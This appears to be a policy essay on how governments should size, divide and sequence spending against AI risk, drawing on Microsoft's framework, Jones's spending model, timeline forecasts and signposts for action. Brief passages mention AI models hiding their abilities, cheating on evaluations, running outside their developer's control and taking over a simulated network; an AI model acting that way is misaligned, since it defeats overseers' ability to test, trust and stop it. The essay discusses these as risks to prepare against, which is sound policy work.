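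The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier scan, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, sorted 831 measures from 13 documents. More than a third (295) concerned operational processes, including 127 on testing and auditing. Another 125 concerned risk management.

These counts are a poor guide to a budget. If 13 documents each recommend testing, they add 13 entries, even if another test would achieve little, while a vaccine factory is a single entry. The MIT researchers warn that their database covers what people propose, not what organisations use or what works. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compared the earlier scan with what organisations did after AI incidents, and had to add four categories to the scan's original four. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 71 of the 100 largest companies report some measures against AI risk but rarely link them to a particular risk, so an outsider cannot tell whether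 two measures overlap or which risks they leave uncovered.

Microsoft's framework of December 2026 proposes a complete set of measures. Governments would have to test the most advanced models before release. To prevent misuse, cloud providers would check who is buying large amounts of computing power, and the most consequential AI systems would have an external mechanism for stopping them. To build resilience, governments and companies would repair important software and improve DNA screening before a capability spreads. Countries would also make their test results comparable and rehearse their response to cross-border incidents together.

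*Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. The law would bar private companies from using AI to break encryption, and from letting AI build ever more capable AI with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight.

Microsoft rents out computing power, sells security software and builds AI models, so some of these rules would bring it customers, and it could afford to comply with others more easily than a small competitor could. It would also benefit from predictable rules. In July, Smith complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). But at least one of Smith's ideas would work against the company. He told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030, the computing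 power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory instead of at a company like Microsoft.

The package has a large gap because, according to Constantin, Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from government testing to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet. In December, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous capability that a government had tested in a closed model could therefore spread a few months later through open-weight models it had never tested. The framework's summary also proposes stronger public control of some AI activities but includes no safeguard against a government that abuses that control.

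*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has different omissions. It lists ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of a power to stop a model and of stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which would include publishing a model's weights. None of the ten concerns hospitals, vaccines or software repair.

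Neither package does much to set priorities. Microsoft's summary presents all four parts of its agenda as things to act on now and gives no sums of money. The full document has seven pages on legal limits for dangerous capabilities and two on building societal resilience, but page counts are a poor guide to spending. A finance minister would learn what to fund, but not how much to spend on each measure or what to cut if money ran short.

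### How large should the total be?

A government could divide its budget perfectly and still spend far too little or too much overall. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the COVID-19 pandemic to consider how large the total should be. Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's yearly output, in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

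In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a risk of extinction that strikes once, at the end of ten years. The baseline assumptions are:

- If nobody spends anything, the risk is 1%.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- A sum equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
- People value only their own lives, and not those of future generations.

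If they spend a share *s* of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10*s*)

The best share is 15.8%, or about $13,000 a year for each American, and it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
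| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The risk strikes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The risk strikes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

More effective measures can justify less spending, because they achieve the needed reduction in risk sooner. The best share is zero if the measures are weak enough or the risk is small enough, for instance if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

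Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% in 65.1%, so fewer than 2% of them justified spending something but less than 1%. However, each simulation assumes that people know how large the risk is and how well spending works. For a government that had to choose one share without knowing either, the same equations give a best share of about 12% if the risk is still ten years away.

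The model's weakest assumption is how effective spending is, because nobody has measured how much a year's GDP would reduce extinction risk. Even 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Todd counts only thousands of people working full-time on reducing AI risk, so suddenly spending that much might mostly raise their salaries. The model also takes the development of AI as given, so it cannot show whether halting development would be more cost-effective.

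*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar figure by a different method. Even on very low estimates of the risk, its model implies that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk completely. No available measure can do that. Both models support spending far more than a token amount if the money can reduce the risk appreciably, but neither gives a figure that a finance ministry could adopt.

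### When will advanced AI arrive?

The date matters for the division of the budget because a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate is no help if the danger arrives in three. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. Toby Ord's Forethought essay collects other forecasts, including one from the head of Anthropic:

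| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (early 2025) | AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything | 2026–2027 | "Almost certainly" by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
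| Superforecasters in the survey | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | Not given |
| Experts in the survey | The same | 2050 | Middle half from 2039 to 2065 |

The survey's dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert and the typical superforecaster both considered 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2039 falls from 25% to about 20%.

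Some of the disagreement is about definitions. One reader of the Forethought essay objected that Ord's own examples of transformative AI might arrive years apart. Developers also have an incentive to predict an early date, since doing so may attract investors.

But AI may progress faster than the experts expect. The typical expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. While the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that task length doubled every three months, it would pass eight hours in about four months.

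Forecasts also change direction. Among the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. A government that followed the latest forecasts would have slowed its preparations in 2025 and sped them up again a few months later.

Ord concludes that planners should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree too much for any of them to be confident of a narrow range, and many of their own forecasts are wide. Ord warns that this uncertainty does not entitle officials to pick whichever credible date suits them. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it won't. Officials also cannot wait for the date to become clear, because by then only crude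 responses will be left.

In the Forethought essay, Ord recommends putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. But slow projects keep most of their value. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI arrives before a five-year project produces results, the project loses only a fifth of its expected benefit. Ord thinks the world at large hedges too little against early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much.

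Plans for a late arrival should also depend less on today's circumstances. Ord points out that by 2035, American export controls may have helped China by pushing it to build its own chip industry.

### Splitting a budget between early and late

Suppose a government divides its budget between measures that pay off only if AI arrives early, such as an emergency shutdown plan, and measures that pay off only if it arrives late, such as a new research field. Returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the money adds the same benefit. If the chance of early arrival is *p* and the share for early measures is *a*, the expected benefit depends on:

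*p* × ln(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *a*)

This is largest when *a* equals *p*. A government that puts the chance of early arrival at 30% should spend 30% of the budget on early measures.

Now suppose that experts put the chance anywhere from 20% to 70%. That is a realistic range for the next five or six years. Ord's forecast gives about 20% for the next five, and Kokotajlo's implies 63% by the end of the next US presidential term. Minimising the largest regret then gives a share of about 45%. With logarithmic returns, a badly divided budget does as much good as a smaller one that is divided well, so the regret can be expressed as the part of the budget that the government in effect wastes:

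| Share for early measures | Waste if the chance is 20% | Waste if the chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 44% |
| 44.5% | 12% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% | 8% |
| 70% | 41% | None |

An even split is nearly as good as the exact answer, while siding with either group of experts risks wasting over 40% of the money. The exact answer still depends on whose forecasts are considered credible. If the lowest credible estimate were 5% instead of 20%, the share would fall to 35%.

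The best split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If benefits grew with the square root of spending, a government that put the chance at 20% should spend only 6% on early measures, and one that put it at 70% should spend 84%. The disagreement between experts would then matter much more.

### What to do first

Some measures help no matter when AI arrives, so they don't belong in either half of that budget. The cheap ones should come first. For example, a government can name a lead agency for each type of crisis, collect the phone numbers of cloud providers and pay for offline hospital records.

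A government should start at the same time on capabilities that take longer to build, such as training people to test models, locating large data centres, developing ways to verify a treaty and building vaccine factories. A good way to choose them is to ask, as Mengesha and colleagues do, whether a competent government could improvise the capability in time. The latest safe starting date depends on how long the work takes, so a verification system that needs six years and must be ready by 2033 has to be started by 2027. Starting too early wastes some money but reduces the risk that the government lacks the system when it needs it.

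Costly measures, such as compulsory licences, limits on how companies use AI internally, or a halt to training, can wait for signposts, but the legal authority to impose them should be established beforehand. Microsoft proposes doing this through legislation, with powers that begin with demands for information and extra testing and rise to restrictions on computing power.

Supporters of an immediate halt will object that this order puts the most important measure last. They are right if the danger may come without signposts that anyone can recognise in time, or if a halt will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

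### Signposts for the four measures

Each of the four measures needs its own signposts. The thresholds in this table are illustrative, and each country would have to set its own:

| Measure | Signpost | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Estimates of a model's ability differ more than fourfold depending on how testers treat cheating | Keep safeguards on even if the model passes, and give testers access to the company's internal systems |
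| Evaluation | AI completes most research tasks that take a developer's staff a week | Test new models before the company uses them internally |
| Societal resilience | Hospitals take longer to install urgent patches than attackers take to exploit the flaws | Move money from finding flaws to installing repairs |
| Societal resilience | An open-weight model matches a withheld closed model within three months | Stop relying on a head start, and fund defences that are already in place when an attack begins |
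| Government capability | In an unannounced drill, officials take more than six hours to shut down a rogue model | Fix the slowest step before adding new reporting duties |
| Government capability | A model runs outside its developer's control for more than a day | Temporarily restrict similar models, subject to review by a court |
| International coordination | The United States and China each let inspectors count the chips in a data centre | Begin negotiating binding limits, and offer a pause if the other side pauses too |
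| International coordination | UN members have no framework by late November 2027, a year after Guterres asked for one | Work with a smaller group of willing countries, and spend more on resilience |

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, would have triggered the signpost about cheating in June 2026.

Signposts should also allow a government to relax. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete stopped growing for a year, the government could postpone costly measures and move money to slower projects.

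The same calculation as before can show how far a signpost should shift the budget. Suppose everyone agrees that a signpost has an 80% chance of appearing within two years if AI will arrive early, and a 20% chance if it will arrive late. If the signpost appears, the experts' range of 20–70% for the probability of early arrival should rise to 50–90%, and the budget share for early measures should rise from 45% to 72%. If it does not appear, the range should fall to 6–37% and the share to 20%. The experts could therefore agree in advance on how to change the budget, even while they still disagree about the date.

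However, they may not agree on what a signpost means. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters because people disagreed significantly about what measurements of AI's research ability would imply. Some expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt its effects would be so dramatic. Signposts such as patching times avoid this problem, because a hospital that patches flaws more slowly than attackers exploit them needs to speed up, whatever one believes about AI research.

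### Triggers that come late, get ignored or go out of date

AI capabilities can advance faster than a government can respond to a trigger. One of the first two models to take over the AI Security Institute's simulated network did so in most of its attempts. A government that had planned to start drafting rules after the first success would have had no time to draft them before a model could do it reliably.

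Separate signposts for preparing and for acting are helpful. Suppose a government wants licences in place by the time AI can complete 24-hour tasks, and needs six months to prepare. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every three months, the government should start preparing when AI reaches six-hour tasks. To allow for doubling every two months, it should start at three-hour tasks. If the first signpost proves a false alarm, the government has only done some paperwork early. Because a model may hide its abilities, some safeguards should not depend on signposts.

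People may also ignore a trigger when acting on it would set them back. A government that feared losing a technological race might loosen its commitments, as Anthropic did. To make inaction harder, a legislature could pass a law that puts a restriction into effect once an independent body confirms that the signpost has appeared, unless the legislature votes to stop it within 30 days. The body should have its own budget and no stake in the companies. Because the body could be wrong, the restriction should lapse after a few months unless the legislature renews it.

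A list of triggers can also stay focused on past threats, as Britain's influenza plan did. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks dangerous capabilities that the company believes could emerge in the short to medium term, and the company expects to revise the framework significantly. Revision is necessary, but it also lets companies and governments drop promises that have become inconvenient. A reasonable compromise is to make triggers easy to add and hard to remove. An expert panel might be able to add one within a week, while removing one would require published reasons and a six-month delay. The government could also keep perhaps a tenth of its budget in reserve and review the whole list after any serious incident that fits none of the existing categories.
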